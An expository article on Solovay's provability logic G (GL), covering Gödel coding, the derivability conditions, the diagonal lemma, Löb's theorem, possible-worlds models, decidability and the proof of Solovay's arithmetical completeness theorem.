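# Solovay's provability logic G, fixed-point sentences and self-referential reasoning

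## How a formal theory can talk about its own proofs

Provability logic is the branch of modal logic in which the box, □, means "it is provable that". The proofs are those of one fixed formal theory, by default Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the natural numbers. Its central system is G, which most recent authors call GL, after Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb. In 1976 Robert Solovay showed that the theorems of G are exactly the propositional laws of provability that PA can prove. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, part of the philosophical interest is that this box has a single, undisputed meaning, unlike the box of necessity or of knowledge.

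The subject goes back to 1931, when Gödel constructed a sentence of arithmetic that is provably equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has no proof. G can be used to reason about such sentences, even though its own formulas cannot refer to themselves. Its laws also apply to an idealised reasoner or a program that reasons about its own proofs, as long as those proofs behave enough like PA's. All of this depends on PA being able to prove things about proofs, even though it is a theory about numbers.

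### Turning proofs into numbers

A formal theory consists of a precisely defined language, axioms and rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of formulas in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The theory proves a formula A if some proof ends with A. This definition does not depend on what the formulas mean, so a computer can check a proof line by line.

The language of PA has a symbol 0, a symbol s for the successor of a number (the next number after it), symbols for addition, multiplication and equality, and the usual logical vocabulary. Under the axioms, 0 is not the successor of any number, and different numbers have different successors. Two equations define addition, and two more define multiplication. The remaining axioms are instances of induction, the principle that if 0 has a property the language can express, and the property passes from each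 number to the next, then every number has it. The numeral for a number n, which is its name in this language, is 0 with n copies of s in front. Logicians generally take PA to be sound, meaning that everything it proves is true of the natural numbers, and the discussion below also assumes this.

Statements about numbers can refer to formulas if each formula is coded as a number. Benjamin Church's *Provability Logic* (2022) does this with prime powers. Each symbol is assigned a positive whole number. To code a string of symbols, the first prime is raised to the number of the first symbol, the second prime to the number of the second symbol, and so on, and the results are multiplied. If 0 has number 1 and = has number 2, the formula 0 = 0 has the code 2¹ · 3² · 5¹ = 90. Every number factors into primes in only one way, so the formula can be recovered from its code. The same method codes a list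 of formulas, and hence a proof, as a single number. The notation ⌜A⌝ stands for the numeral of A's code.

Now take the relation "p is the code of a proof of the sentence with code x". A computer can decide whether it holds for any given pair of numbers, and PA can represent every relation of that sort. So there is an arithmetical formula Proof(p, x) such that PA proves each instance where the relation holds and refutes each instance where it fails. The provability predicate is then

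Prov(x) = ∃p Proof(p, x),

In Peano arithmetic (PA), the formula Prov(x) means "some number codes a proof of the sentence with code x". If a sentence A has a proof, PA can prove Prov(⌜A⌝), where ⌜A⌝ is the code of A, by checking the number that codes the proof. If A has no proof, PA can prove of each particular number that it does not code a proof of A, but it does not follow that PA can prove the general statement that no number does.

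### The derivability conditions

It is convenient to write □A for Prov(⌜A⌝). The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* warns that this is slightly misleading, since A looks like a part of □A when only the numeral of its code occurs there. With that in mind, these are the three derivability conditions:

- **D1.** If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
- **D2.** PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
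- **D3.** PA proves □A → □□A.

D1 means that whenever a sentence has a proof in PA, PA can prove that it has one. This is the easy case just described, where we put the code of the proof into Proof. D2 means that PA can prove that its own theorems are closed under modus ponens, the rule that leads from A and A → B to B. Joining a proof of A to a proof of A → B and adding B as a last line gives a proof of B, and PA can carry out this argument for the codes. D3 means that D1 is itself a theorem of PA. Proving D3 requires formalising the whole argument for D1 inside arithmetic, which takes about a dozen tedious pages by the same chapter's estimate.

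David Hilbert and Paul Bernays used a more complicated set of conditions in their 1939 textbook. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, took four from them and added D3, and later logicians noticed that three of his five are enough. Those three are still the standard test. *Infinitary provability logic* (2026), for example, checks a new provability predicate against them. But a predicate can satisfy all three without expressing provability, as "x is the code of a sentence" does. The conditions capture only the properties of Prov that certain proofs use, and they leave out much of its meaning.

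### True, provable, provably provable

The sentence 1 + 1 = 2 is true, and PA proves it. By D1, PA also proves □(1 + 1 = 2), so the sentence is provably provable. Simple examples like this one make it easy to confuse truth, provability and provable provability.

Let ⊥ be a fixed contradiction, such as ¬(0 = 0). Then ¬□⊥ expresses that PA proves no contradiction. This consistency statement is true, given that PA is sound, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA does not prove it. D1 therefore has to be a rule ("if PA proves A, then...") and cannot be strengthened to the implication A → □A, which has a true antecedent and a false consequent when A is ¬□⊥.

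A stranger consequence is that PA never proves any sentence to be unprovable. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, and PA can prove this. So if PA proved that even one sentence has no proof in PA, it would also prove its own consistency.

A sentence is provable in PA exactly when it is provably provable there. If PA proves □A, then □A is true because PA is sound, so PA proves A. Church shows that a condition weaker than soundness is enough, namely that the theory never proves "some number has property F" while refuting F for 0, for 1, for 2 and so on. Some consistent theories fail this condition too. Let T be PA plus the axiom "PA proves ⊥". T is consistent because PA cannot refute the new axiom. But T proves that PA is inconsistent, and since T contains PA, it also proves that T is inconsistent. So ⊥ is provably provable in T, though T does not prove ⊥.

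Even for PA, the step from □A to A can be shown safe in general only from outside the theory. The schema □A → A, "whatever is provable is true", is called reflection. By Löb's theorem, PA proves an instance of it only when it already proves A.

### The diagonal lemma

The remaining ingredient is self-reference. Under the prime-power coding, a sentence cannot contain the numeral of its own code. A formula's code is always larger than the number of symbols in the formula, and the numeral of a number n takes more than n symbols to write, so the numeral of the code is longer than the formula itself. A sentence of PA also cannot refer to itself with a word like "this", because, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Self reference* observes, the language of arithmetic has no demonstratives.

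The diagonal lemma gets round the difficulty. For every arithmetical formula C(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence B such that

PA proves B ↔ C(⌜B⌝).

The construction, in the compact form of *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026), starts with an operation on codes. Take a formula with one free variable and substitute for the variable the numeral of the formula's own code. If "u + 0 = u" has code n, the result is the sentence "n + 0 = n", with the numeral of n in both places. Call the code of the result diag(n). The operation is mechanical, so PA has a formula Diag(u, v) that represents "v is diag(u)". Then:

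1. Given C, let A(u) be the formula ∃v (Diag(u, v) ∧ C(v)). In words, "the result of substituting into formula number u its own code has property C".
2. A(u) is itself a formula with one free variable, so it has a code. Call it a.
3. Let B be the sentence A(a), with the numeral of a in place of u.

B was formed by substituting a, the code of A(u), for u in A(u). This is the operation diag, so diag(a) is the code of B. PA can prove that diag(a) = ⌜B⌝ and that this is the only output. PA therefore proves that B, which is the sentence "some v is diag(a) and has property C", is equivalent to C(⌜B⌝), which is "the sentence with code ⌜B⌝ has property C".

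Church compares this with an English sentence in the style of the philosopher W. V. Quine. A version of it is: "is unprovable when preceded by its quotation" is unprovable when preceded by its quotation. The sentence describes a recipe (take this phrase and put its quotation in front) that produces the sentence itself, so it refers to itself without using "I" or "this". In the lemma, A(u) is the phrase and the numeral of a is the quotation. Serény, in *The diagonal lemma as the formalized Grelling paradox*, quotes a logician who knows of nobody with a fully satisfying understanding of why the lemma works. Still, each step is easy to verify, and B, though very long, is an ordinary sentence about numbers.

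Taking ¬Prov(x) for C gives a Gödel sentence, a sentence p for which PA proves p ↔ ¬□p. Taking Prov(x) gives a Henkin sentence, for which PA proves p ↔ □p.

### From Gödel's sentence to a modal logic

*On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* (2023) recounts that Gödel used the technique in 1931 without stating the general lemma, which Rudolf Carnap first isolated in 1934. In 1933 Gödel published a short paper that treated provability as a modal operator. The paper mainly translated intuitionistic logic into the modal system S4, where □p → p is an axiom. At the end he remarked that the box of S4 cannot mean provability in a particular formal system that contains arithmetic, because the system would then prove its own consistency.

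There the matter rested until 1952, when Leon Henkin sent a problem to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. Construct a formula, with code q, that expresses that the formula with code q is provable. Is it provable, or independent? For Gödel's sentence a short argument settles the question, but here neither answer leads to any obvious contradiction. Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that it depends on which formula one uses to express provability. Halbach and Visser, in *The Henkin Sentence* (2014), explain his point with simpler examples due to Henkin. In a language with enough function symbols there is a compound term t that names the code of the sentence

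t ≠ t ∧ Prov(t).

We can define a new predicate, "x ≠ t and Prov(x)", where t names the sentence "t ≠ t and Prov(t)". It holds of exactly the same sentences as Prov, since it excludes only the sentence t names, which begins with t ≠ t and so has no proof. That sentence ascribes this new "provability" to itself, and the theory refutes it. A similar construction gives a sentence that ascribes "provability" to itself and that the theory proves.

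In a 1954 review, Henkin objected that a predicate with such a clause added expresses a different proposition, even though it applies to the same sentences. The objection seems right, but it requires an account of what a formula "expresses", and nobody had one. Löb avoided the need for one by requiring only that the predicate satisfy his conditions (the rigged predicate above violates D2), and he proved that every Henkin sentence is then provable. His first draft dealt only with Henkin's problem. The referee suggested the general theorem, and Halbach and Visser report that the referee was Henkin, who confirmed it to Visser.

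PA itself proves a form of Löb's theorem, □(□A → A) → □A, which became the characteristic axiom of G. Timothy Smiley first wrote it down as a modal principle in a 1963 paper on the logical basis of ethics that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, did not consider arithmetic. Serious work on the modal logic of provability began only in the early 1970s, when logicians in several countries independently found the main results. Among them were Dick de Jongh, Giovanni Sambin and Claudio Bernardi, who studied sentences like Gödel's and Henkin's by purely modal means.

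### Realizations, and a puzzle

A realization translates the modal language into arithmetic. It is a function f that assigns a sentence of arithmetic to each letter p, q, ... and extends to all modal formulas as follows: f(⊥) is ⊥, f leaves the logical connectives as they are, and f(□A) is Prov(⌜f(A)⌝).

Take the formula □p → □□p, and suppose that f assigns to p the sentence S. Then f(□p) is Prov(⌜S⌝). To translate □□p, apply the clause for the box again, this time to □p, which gives Prov(⌜Prov(⌜S⌝)⌝). The whole formula becomes

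Prov(⌜S⌝) → Prov(⌜Prov(⌜S⌝)⌝).

In a realization of □p → □□p, an arithmetical sentence S replaces p. If S is 0 = 0, which has code 90, the antecedent is Prov applied to the numeral of 90, and the consequent is Prov applied to the numeral of the antecedent's code, an enormous number. By D3, PA proves the implication whatever S is. But PA does not prove every realization of □p → p. For instance, when S is ⊥, the realization is □⊥ → ⊥, which amounts to the consistency statement. A modal formula is in effect a pattern for arithmetical sentences, and the formulas that matter for G are those whose every realization PA proves.

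Modal formulas leave out much of the structure of the arithmetical sentences they translate to, however. They consist of letters, connectives and boxes. The modal language has no numerals, codes or quantifiers, and no operation for substituting a formula's name into the formula, so the construction behind the diagonal lemma cannot even begin there. The letter p by itself carries no information about how the sentence f assigns to it was constructed. Yet the subject arose from sentences constructed in arithmetic by diagonalisation. This raises the question of how a logic whose formulas cannot name themselves can prove anything about self-referential sentences.

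## The axioms of G and how to tell what follows from them

Whether G proves anything about self-referential sentences depends on what follows from its axioms, and it has only a few kinds of axiom. Its formulas consist of letters, the constant ⊥, the propositional connectives and □, with ◇A as short for ¬□¬A. The axioms are all the formulas of these forms:

1. propositional tautologies, including those with boxes in them, such as □p ∨ ¬□p;
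2. □(A → B) → (□A → □B), the distribution axiom;
3. □(□A → A) → □A, Löb's axiom.

The two rules are modus ponens, which leads from A and A → B to B, and necessitation, which leads from a theorem A to the theorem □A. Necessitation is the modal counterpart of the derivability condition D1, and distribution is the counterpart of D2. The counterpart of D3 is not an axiom, but it follows from the axioms and rules.

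If we drop Löb's axiom from G, we get K, the basic system that the best-known modal logics extend. G itself has several names in the literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists GL, L, KW, K4W and PrL. Japaridze and de Jongh write L in their handbook chapter *The Logic of Provability* (1998).

Necessitation, like D1, applies only to theorems. Japaridze and de Jongh therefore allow only modus ponens in a derivation from assumptions, which starts from the assumptions and the theorems of the logic.

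Many proofs in G use the derived rule that if A → B is a theorem, so is □A → □B. Necessitation gives □(A → B), and distribution then gives □A → □B.

### Deriving □A → □□A

The modal form of D3 is □A → □□A, which modal logicians call axiom 4. We derive it by applying Löb's axiom to A ∧ □A, which we call B, instead of to A.

1. □B → □A, because B → A is a tautology and we may box both sides.
2. A → (□B → B). Assume A and □B. Line 1 gives □A, and A together with □A is B.
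3. □A → □(□B → B), from line 2 by boxing both sides.
4. □(□B → B) → □B, which is Löb's axiom for B.
5. □A → □B, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □B → □□A, because B → □A is a tautology.
7. □A → □□A, from lines 5 and 6.

MIT lecture notes also titled *The Logic of Provability* credit de Jongh with showing that □A → □□A is redundant as a separate axiom. *Intuitionistic and Constructive Modal Logics for Classical Modal Logicians* (2026) includes it anyway, defining G as K4 (K plus that axiom) plus Löb's axiom. *Intuitionistic Gödel-Löb logic, à la Simpson* (2023) does the same, and a footnote there points out that K would be enough. K and K4 give the same theorems once Löb's axiom is added.

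*Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) states the principle but wrongly adds that G does not adopt it in full, on the grounds that it holds only for "provability formulae". The derivation above places no restriction on A. The mistake may come from confusing the principle with A → □A, which holds when A has the form □C (it is then □C → □□C) but fails for some other formulas, such as ¬□⊥.

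Löb's rule, which leads from the theorem □A → A to the theorem A, may also cause confusion. It is weaker than Löb's axiom. *Cyclic Henkin Logic* (2021) discusses unusual provability predicates that satisfy the rule but not D3. Authors who characterise G by the rule therefore nearly always add □A → □□A as an axiom, as *Constructive Provability Logic* (2012) observes, which is unnecessary with Löb's axiom.

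The principle also matters for replacing one formula by another. If G proves A ↔ B, then we can exchange A and B anywhere, even inside boxes. If we are only assuming A ↔ B, we must assume that it is provable as well as true. Truth alone is not enough, because 0 = 0 and the consistency statement ¬□⊥ are both true in arithmetic, hence equivalent, but PA proves only the first. We write the combined assumption as ⊡(A ↔ B), which is short for (A ↔ B) ∧ □(A ↔ B). From it, G proves C(A) ↔ C(B) for every formula C, however deeply the boxes in C are nested.

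### Why G differs from T, S4 and S5

The best-known modal logics have the same formulas as G and share its tautologies, distribution axiom and rules. Boolos (2010), in *GL and other systems of propositional modal logic*, stresses that they nevertheless differ greatly from G in what they prove. T is K plus reflection, □A → A. S4 is T plus □A → □□A, and S5 is S4 plus ◇A → □◇A. Reflection is plausible if the box means "it is necessary that" or "it is known that". In G it leads to a contradiction, and the single instance □⊥ → ⊥ is enough:

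1. □⊥ → ⊥, by reflection.
2. □(□⊥ → ⊥), from line 1 by necessitation.
3. □⊥, from line 2 and Löb's axiom for ⊥.

Lines 1 and 3 give ⊥. So "whatever is provable is true" cannot be a law of G, even though it is true of PA. The argument needs line 2, which assumes that the theory itself proves reflection. Solovay's second system, G′, keeps reflection but avoids the contradiction by giving up necessitation.

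Even without reflection, adding the other S5 axiom, ◇A → □◇A, to G makes □⊥ provable. If A is a tautology, ◇A is equivalent to ¬□⊥, so the axiom becomes ¬□⊥ → □¬□⊥. Since ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, Löb's axiom gives □¬□⊥ → □⊥. Together these imply ¬□⊥ → □⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥. The resulting logic is consistent, but in it the theory is provably inconsistent. Adding A → □A to G has the same effect (take ¬□⊥ for A), and *Intuitionistic and Constructive Modal Logics for Classical Modal Logicians* calls the resulting logic "degenerate".

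G also has theorems that would look absurd if the box meant necessity. One is □◇A → □B, for any A and B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Provability Logic* derives it in nine lines, which I summarize here. A contradiction implies ¬A, so G proves □⊥ → □¬A, and by contraposition ◇A → ¬□⊥. Boxing both sides gives □◇A → □¬□⊥. By Löb's axiom, □¬□⊥ implies □⊥, which in turn implies □B. Since ◇A means that ¬A is unprovable, this theorem is the modal form of the fact, already mentioned, that PA is inconsistent if it proves any sentence unprovable.

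### Models made of worlds

A derivation shows that a formula is a theorem of G, but failing to find one shows very little. We need models to establish that G does not prove a formula.

A possible-worlds model has three parts: a non-empty set of worlds, an accessibility relation R between them, and a valuation, which fixes the worlds at which each letter is true. If wRv holds, logicians say that w "sees" v. The connectives work at each world as they do in truth tables, and ⊥ is false everywhere. For the box,

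□A is true at w if and only if A is true at every world that w sees.

It follows that ◇A is true at w when w sees at least one world where A is true. If w sees no world, □A is true at w for every A, including ⊥.

PA is in fact consistent, but it cannot refute □⊥, so the models allow end worlds, where □⊥ is true. We can think of the worlds as situations that PA cannot rule out, most of which are not the actual one.

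In a model for G, R must be transitive, so that if w sees u and u sees v, then w sees v. R must also be conversely well-founded, which means there is no infinite ascending chain in which w₁ sees w₂, w₂ sees w₃, and so on. No world can see itself, because repeating that world would produce an infinite chain.

The reason for these conditions is easiest to see if we rewrite Löb's axiom with diamonds. Put ¬A in place of A and take the contrapositive. The result is

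◇A → ◇(A ∧ □¬A).

An A-world is a world where A is true. The formula means that if w sees an A-world, then w sees a last one, an A-world that sees no A-worlds. We can find one by starting at any A-world that w sees and moving to another A-world whenever the current one sees one. By transitivity, w sees every world on this path. The path must end because there are no infinite chains, and it can only end at a last A-world.

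The axiom can fail if either condition does not hold. Given an infinite ascending chain, let p be true at exactly the worlds on it. Then each p-world sees another, so none is last. Or suppose that w sees u and u sees v, but w does not see v. Let p be true only at u and v. Then u is the only p-world that w sees, and it is not last, because it sees v. So Löb's axiom is true at all worlds under every valuation exactly when R satisfies both conditions. No first-order formula about R can express the absence of infinite ascending chains, but, as *A formal proof of modal completeness for provability logic* (2021) points out, this propositional schema expresses it together with transitivity.

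### Two countermodels

All the axioms of G are true at every world of these models, and the rules preserve this. So if a formula is false at one world of one such model, G does not prove it.

□p → p is not a theorem of G, because it fails in a model with a single world w where p is false and from which no world is accessible. □p is true at w because there is no accessible world where p is false, so the implication is false at w. The same model refutes □⊥ → ⊥.

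A countermodel to □p ∨ □¬p needs three worlds. Let u and v be accessible from w, let no world be accessible from u or v, and let p be true at u and false at v. Then □p is false at w because p is false at v, and □¬p is false at w because p is true at u. Under the arithmetical reading, the formula means that PA either proves or refutes p. Some sentences are undecidable in PA, so the formula should not be a theorem of G.

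### Completeness

The converse also holds: if G does not prove a formula, some model refutes it. Krister Segerberg proved this in 1971, and de Jongh and Saul Kripke proved it independently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Segerberg was unaware that the logic had anything to do with arithmetic. He also showed that finite transitive irreflexive trees are enough to refute every unprovable formula ("irreflexive" means that no world sees itself). In a tree, one world, the root, sees all the others, and if two different worlds see the same world, one of the two sees the other. A finite transitive model has no infinite chains exactly when it is irreflexive, so we don't need to check for infinite chains separately.

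Japaridze and de Jongh prove completeness by building a countermodel out of formulas. Suppose that G does not prove A. List the subformulas of A and their negations. A world is a set that contains, for each subformula, either it or its negation, and from which G derives no contradiction. A letter is true at a world if it belongs to the set. Let w see v when

- for every □D in w, both D and □D are in v; and
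- some □C is in v but not in w.

The second clause ensures that no world sees itself. We must now show that a formula is true at a world exactly when it belongs to the set. The only hard case is a formula □C that is not in w, where we need w to see a world that contains ¬C. Such a world exists if □C and ¬C are jointly consistent with the formulas D and □D for every □D in w. Suppose they are not. Then the formulas D and □D imply □C → C. Boxing everything and using □D → □□D, we find that the formulas □D in w imply □(□C → C). By Löb's axiom they then imply □C. Since w contains ¬□C, it would be inconsistent, which contradicts the choice of w.

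Since A is not a theorem, some world contains ¬A, and A is false there. The MIT lecture notes then turn the model into a tree whose worlds are the finite chains that begin at this world. The extensions of each chain are accessible from it.

The usual completeness proof in modal logic uses infinite sets of formulas, and it fails for G because G is not compact. For example, any finite number of the formulas ◇p₀, □(p₀ → ◇p₁), □(p₁ → ◇p₂) and so on can be true together at a world, but all of them together would require an infinite ascending chain, which frames for G cannot contain.

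### Deciding whether a formula is a theorem

The proof also gives a decision procedure. If A has n subformulas, there are at most 2ⁿ worlds to choose from, so only finitely many models need to be checked. G proves A if A holds in all of them. Solovay (1976), in *Provability interpretations of modal logic*, accordingly proved that a computer can decide which modal formulas hold for every arithmetical realization, although no such procedure exists for arithmetic itself.

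A program can do better than list all the models. When w sees v in the construction above, v contains every boxed formula that w contains and at least one more. So if A has k boxed subformulas, no chain has more than k steps. A program can search trees of this depth one branch at a time, using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of A. The decision problem for G is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. The decision problems for K, T and S4 are also PSPACE-complete.

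The complexity is often less of a problem in practice than it sounds. *A primer on provability logic*, written for researchers who use G to study agents that read each other's source code, suggests that most formulas of interest may be short enough for the complexity not to matter. Rajeev Goré and Kelly implemented a search procedure for G without analysing its complexity, but *Optimizing Proof-Search via Linearization for Gödel-Löb Logic with Tree-Hypersequents* (2026) says the procedure probably stays within polynomial memory.

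We can often check short formulas without a program. Take ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥, which means that if the theory is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency. Suppose ¬□⊥ is true at a world w. Then w sees some world, and following a chain upwards from there leads to an end world v, which sees nothing. By transitivity w sees v. Since □⊥ is true at v, ¬□⊥ is false there, so □¬□⊥ is false at w. This argument works at every world of every model, so by completeness G proves the formula. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, in the form that PA itself can prove, is therefore a theorem of propositional modal logic.

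The same reasoning explains □◇A → □B. A world that sees another world also sees an end world, where ◇A is false. So □◇A is true only at end worlds, where every □B is also true.

### Rank and formulas without letters

The formulas ⊥, □⊥ and ¬□¬□⊥ contain no letters, so their truth at a world doesn't depend on the valuation. It depends only on the world's rank, which is the number of steps in the longest chain that starts from it. An end world has rank 0, and a world that sees only end worlds has rank 1. In a finite model every world has a rank.

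A world of rank n sees worlds of every rank below n and no others. It sees no world of rank n or more, because a step to such a world would begin a chain of more than n steps. It sees a world of each lower rank because the ranks along one of its longest chains go down by one at each step, from n to 0, and by transitivity it sees every later world in that chain.

It follows that for a formula A without letters,

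□A is true at rank n if and only if A is true at every rank below n.

If the truth of A depends only on rank, then so does the truth of □A. Since ⊥ is false everywhere and connectives work world by world, the same is true of every formula without letters. We can therefore calculate with ranks instead of models, one row at a time:

| Formula | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
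| ⊥ | false | false | false | false |
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| □□⊥ | true | true | false | false |
| ¬□⊥ | false | true | true | true |
| □¬□⊥ | true | false | false | false |

□⊥ is true at rank 0, where there are no lower ranks, and false at every higher rank. □□⊥ is true at ranks 0 and 1 and false from rank 2 on, because □⊥ is true at every rank below 1 but not at every rank below 2. □¬□⊥, like □⊥, is true only at rank 0, so by completeness G proves □¬□⊥ ↔ □⊥. This means that the theory proves its own consistency if and only if it is inconsistent.

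More generally, □ⁿ⊥, which is ⊥ with n boxes in front, is true at exactly the ranks below n. According to *On GL* (Boolos 2010), one of the oldest results of the subject is that every formula without letters is equivalent to a propositional combination of formulas of the form □ⁿ⊥. For example, □□⊥ → □⊥ is true at every rank except 1. So □(□□⊥ → □⊥) is true at ranks 0 and 1 and false from rank 2 on, which makes it equivalent to □□⊥.

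This also makes such formulas easy to decide. If the boxes in a formula are nested at most d deep, its truth value stays the same from rank d onwards, because each box can delay the last change by at most one rank. So we only need to check ranks 0 to d. The same calculation can find the fixed points of formulas like ¬□p, once we know they exist.

Letters bring back the differences that rank ignores. In the countermodel to □p ∨ □¬p, both u and v have rank 0, and only the letter p distinguishes them. *Provability and interpretability logics with restricted realizations* (2020) examines what happens if a realization may assign to letters only the arithmetical versions of formulas without letters. For a large class of theories, the laws of provability then include

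□(□A → B) ∨ □(⊡B → A),

which G does not prove. To refute it with p for A and q for B, let w see two end worlds, one where q is false and another where q is true and p is false. The model has to branch, and formulas without letters cannot distinguish a branching model from a single line of worlds.

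## What Solovay proved about G

The extra laws that come from restricting realizations disappear once a letter may stand for any sentence of arithmetic. This follows from Solovay's first theorem:

G proves A if and only if PA proves f(A) for every realization f.

The left-to-right direction is soundness, which means that PA can prove every law in G. The converse is completeness, which means that G includes every propositional law of provability that PA can prove. Logicians already knew in the early 1970s that G is sound. Solovay's proof of completeness was the hard part, and later work adapted it to many other logics.

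For soundness, the derivability conditions D1 and D2 cover necessitation and distribution, so only Löb's axiom needs an argument, which uses Löb's theorem. Let A be any arithmetical sentence, and let B be □(□A → A) → □A. Reasoning in PA, assume □B and □(□A → A). D3 gives □□(□A → A), and together with □B this gives □□A by D2. From □(□A → A) and □□A we get □A by D2. So PA proves □B → B, and by Löb's theorem it proves B.

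### From a tree to a function

To prove completeness, suppose that G does not prove A. We need a realization f such that PA does not prove f(A). By modal completeness, there is a finite tree in which A is false at the root. We number its worlds 1, 2, ..., n, with 1 as the root.

The plan is to find arithmetical sentences S₁, ..., Sₙ that are related in PA as the worlds are related in the tree. If world 1 sees world 2, for instance, then PA should prove that S₁ implies ◇S₂. Solovay gets these sentences from a function. He first adds a new world 0, which sees all the others. The version of his construction in Japaridze and de Jongh then defines a function h from numbers to worlds:

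- h(0) = 0.
- If x is the code of a proof of ¬Sⱼ, for some world j that h(x) sees, then h(x + 1) = j.
- Otherwise h(x + 1) = h(x).

Here Sⱼ is the sentence "the limit of h is j", meaning that h has the value j from some number onwards. The function h goes through all proofs in order and moves to a world j only when it reaches a proof that the limit of h is not j. A proof has only one last line, so each x can cause at most one move. Every move follows the accessibility relation and no chain in the tree is infinite, so h makes only finitely many moves and must have a limit.

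### What PA can prove about the limit

The rest of the proof uses four properties of these sentences.

1. PA proves that exactly one of S₀, ..., Sₙ is true.
2. If i sees j, then PA proves Sᵢ → ◇Sⱼ.
3. If i is not 0, then PA proves Sᵢ → □D, where D is the disjunction of the sentences Sⱼ for all worlds j that i sees.
4. S₀ is true.

The argument that h has a limit is simple enough for PA to carry out, which gives property 1.

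For property 2, suppose h ends at i and i sees j. If PA proved ¬Sⱼ, there would be proofs of ¬Sⱼ with arbitrarily large codes, because we can always add useless lines to a proof. One of these codes would come after h had settled at i, and h would then move to j, contradicting the assumption that h ends at i.

For property 3, suppose that h ends at a world i other than 0. Since h started at 0, it must have moved to i when it came to a proof of ¬Sᵢ, so PA proves ¬Sᵢ. For some number z, h(z) = i, and PA can prove this by computing h(z). From i, h can reach only worlds that i sees. PA therefore proves that the limit is i or a world that i sees, and since it also proves ¬Sᵢ, it proves D. If i is an end world, D has no disjuncts and is ⊥.

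The argument above is informal, but properties 2 and 3 require PA itself to prove the implications. The delicate step is from h(z) = i to the existence of a proof of h(z) = i. It works because PA proves that whenever such a computation has a given result, PA proves that it does.

Property 4 needs the soundness of PA. One of the sentences is true. If it were Sᵢ for some i other than 0, then PA would prove ¬Sᵢ, as we just saw, so ¬Sᵢ would also be true, a contradiction. So the true one is S₀, and h never moves. PA can prove h(0) = 0, h(1) = 0 and so on, but it cannot prove S₀, because S₀ implies ◇S₁ by property 2, and PA never proves that a sentence is irrefutable.

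### The realization

For each letter p, let f(p) be the disjunction of the sentences Sⱼ for the worlds j from 1 to n at which p is true. We can now show, for every such world j and every modal formula B, that

- if B is true at j, PA proves Sⱼ → f(B);
- if B is false at j, PA proves Sⱼ → ¬f(B).

For letters this follows from the choice of f and from property 1, and the cases for the connectives are straightforward. The remaining case is a formula □C.

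Suppose □C is true at j. Then C is true at every world k accessible from j, and we may assume that PA proves Sₖ → f(C) for each such k. Let D be the disjunction of these sentences Sₖ. Then PA proves that D implies f(C), and hence that □D implies □f(C). By property 3, Sⱼ implies □D, so Sⱼ implies □f(C).

Now suppose □C is false at j. Then C is false at some world k accessible from j, and PA proves Sₖ → ¬f(C). Hence PA proves f(C) → ¬Sₖ, and therefore also proves □f(C) → □¬Sₖ. But by property 2, Sⱼ implies ◇Sₖ, which is ¬□¬Sₖ. So Sⱼ implies ¬□f(C).

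Since A is false at world 1, PA proves S₁ → ¬f(A). If PA also proved f(A), it would prove ¬S₁. But S₀ is true and world 1 is accessible from world 0, so ◇S₁ is true, which means that PA does not prove ¬S₁. Therefore PA does not prove f(A).

The extra world makes this last step possible. The step requires a true sentence that implies ◇S₁, and S₀ is the only true sentence among the Sⱼ.

In this proof the realization depends on A. Several logicians, including Sergei Artemov, Franco Montagna and Albert Visser, later showed that a single realization works for all formulas. Under this realization, which assigns a fixed sequence of arithmetical sentences to the letters, PA proves the translation of a formula exactly when G proves the formula.

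### Two small trees

For example, the formula □p → p fails in a model whose only world, 1, makes p false. We add world 0, which sees world 1. Since p is not true at any world, f(p) is the empty disjunction ⊥. The realization of □p → p is therefore □⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to the consistency statement ¬□⊥. In this case, the theorem gives the familiar result that PA does not prove its own consistency.

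PA proves S₁ ↔ □⊥. World 1 sees nothing, so S₁ implies □⊥ by property 3. Conversely, if PA proves ⊥, then it also proves ¬S₁, so h moves to world 1 and stays there. Since S₀ is equivalent to ¬S₁, PA also proves S₀ ↔ ¬□⊥. Also, h stays at 0 exactly when PA does not prove ¬S₁, or equivalently, when it does not prove S₀. So PA proves S₀ ↔ ¬□S₀, and S₀ is a Gödel sentence.

A tree with branches gives less familiar sentences. In the branching countermodel to □(□p → q) ∨ □(⊡q → p), the root is 1, the end worlds are 2 and 3, q is true only at 3, and p is true nowhere. So f(p) is ⊥ and f(q) is S₃. Whether h ends at 2 or 3 depends on whether it first comes to a proof of ¬S₂ or of ¬S₃, so S₃ is equivalent to "there is a proof of ¬S₃ whose code is smaller than that of any proof of ¬S₂". Formulas without letters cannot express which of two proofs comes first.

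### Self-reference in the construction

The definition of h mentions the sentences Sⱼ, and each Sⱼ mentions h. To show that this circular definition makes sense, Japaridze and de Jongh use the recursion theorem, which allows a program to use its own code. For any number e, we can write a program that follows the three clauses above but looks for proofs of "the limit of program number e is not j". The recursion theorem implies that for some e, this program and program number e compute the same function, and h is that function.

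*Solovay's Construction via Proof Search* (Becker and Sierra Miranda, 2026) uses the diagonal lemma instead, in a form that produces several sentences at once, each of which may mention its own code and those of the others. The paper's Sᵢ is equivalent to the conjunction of "h reaches i" and ◇Sⱼ for each world j directly above i. The paper also replaces "h reaches i" with a statement about which proofs come first, so it doesn't need to define h. Either way, the proof that G is complete uses sentences of arithmetic that refer to themselves, although the formulas of G cannot.

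For four decades, all known proofs constructed the sentences in essentially this way. When someone on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics asked for important theorems with essentially only one proof, Sambin suggested Solovay's. *Solovay's Completeness without Fixed Points* (Pakhomov, 2017) then gave directly defined sentences that serve the same purpose.

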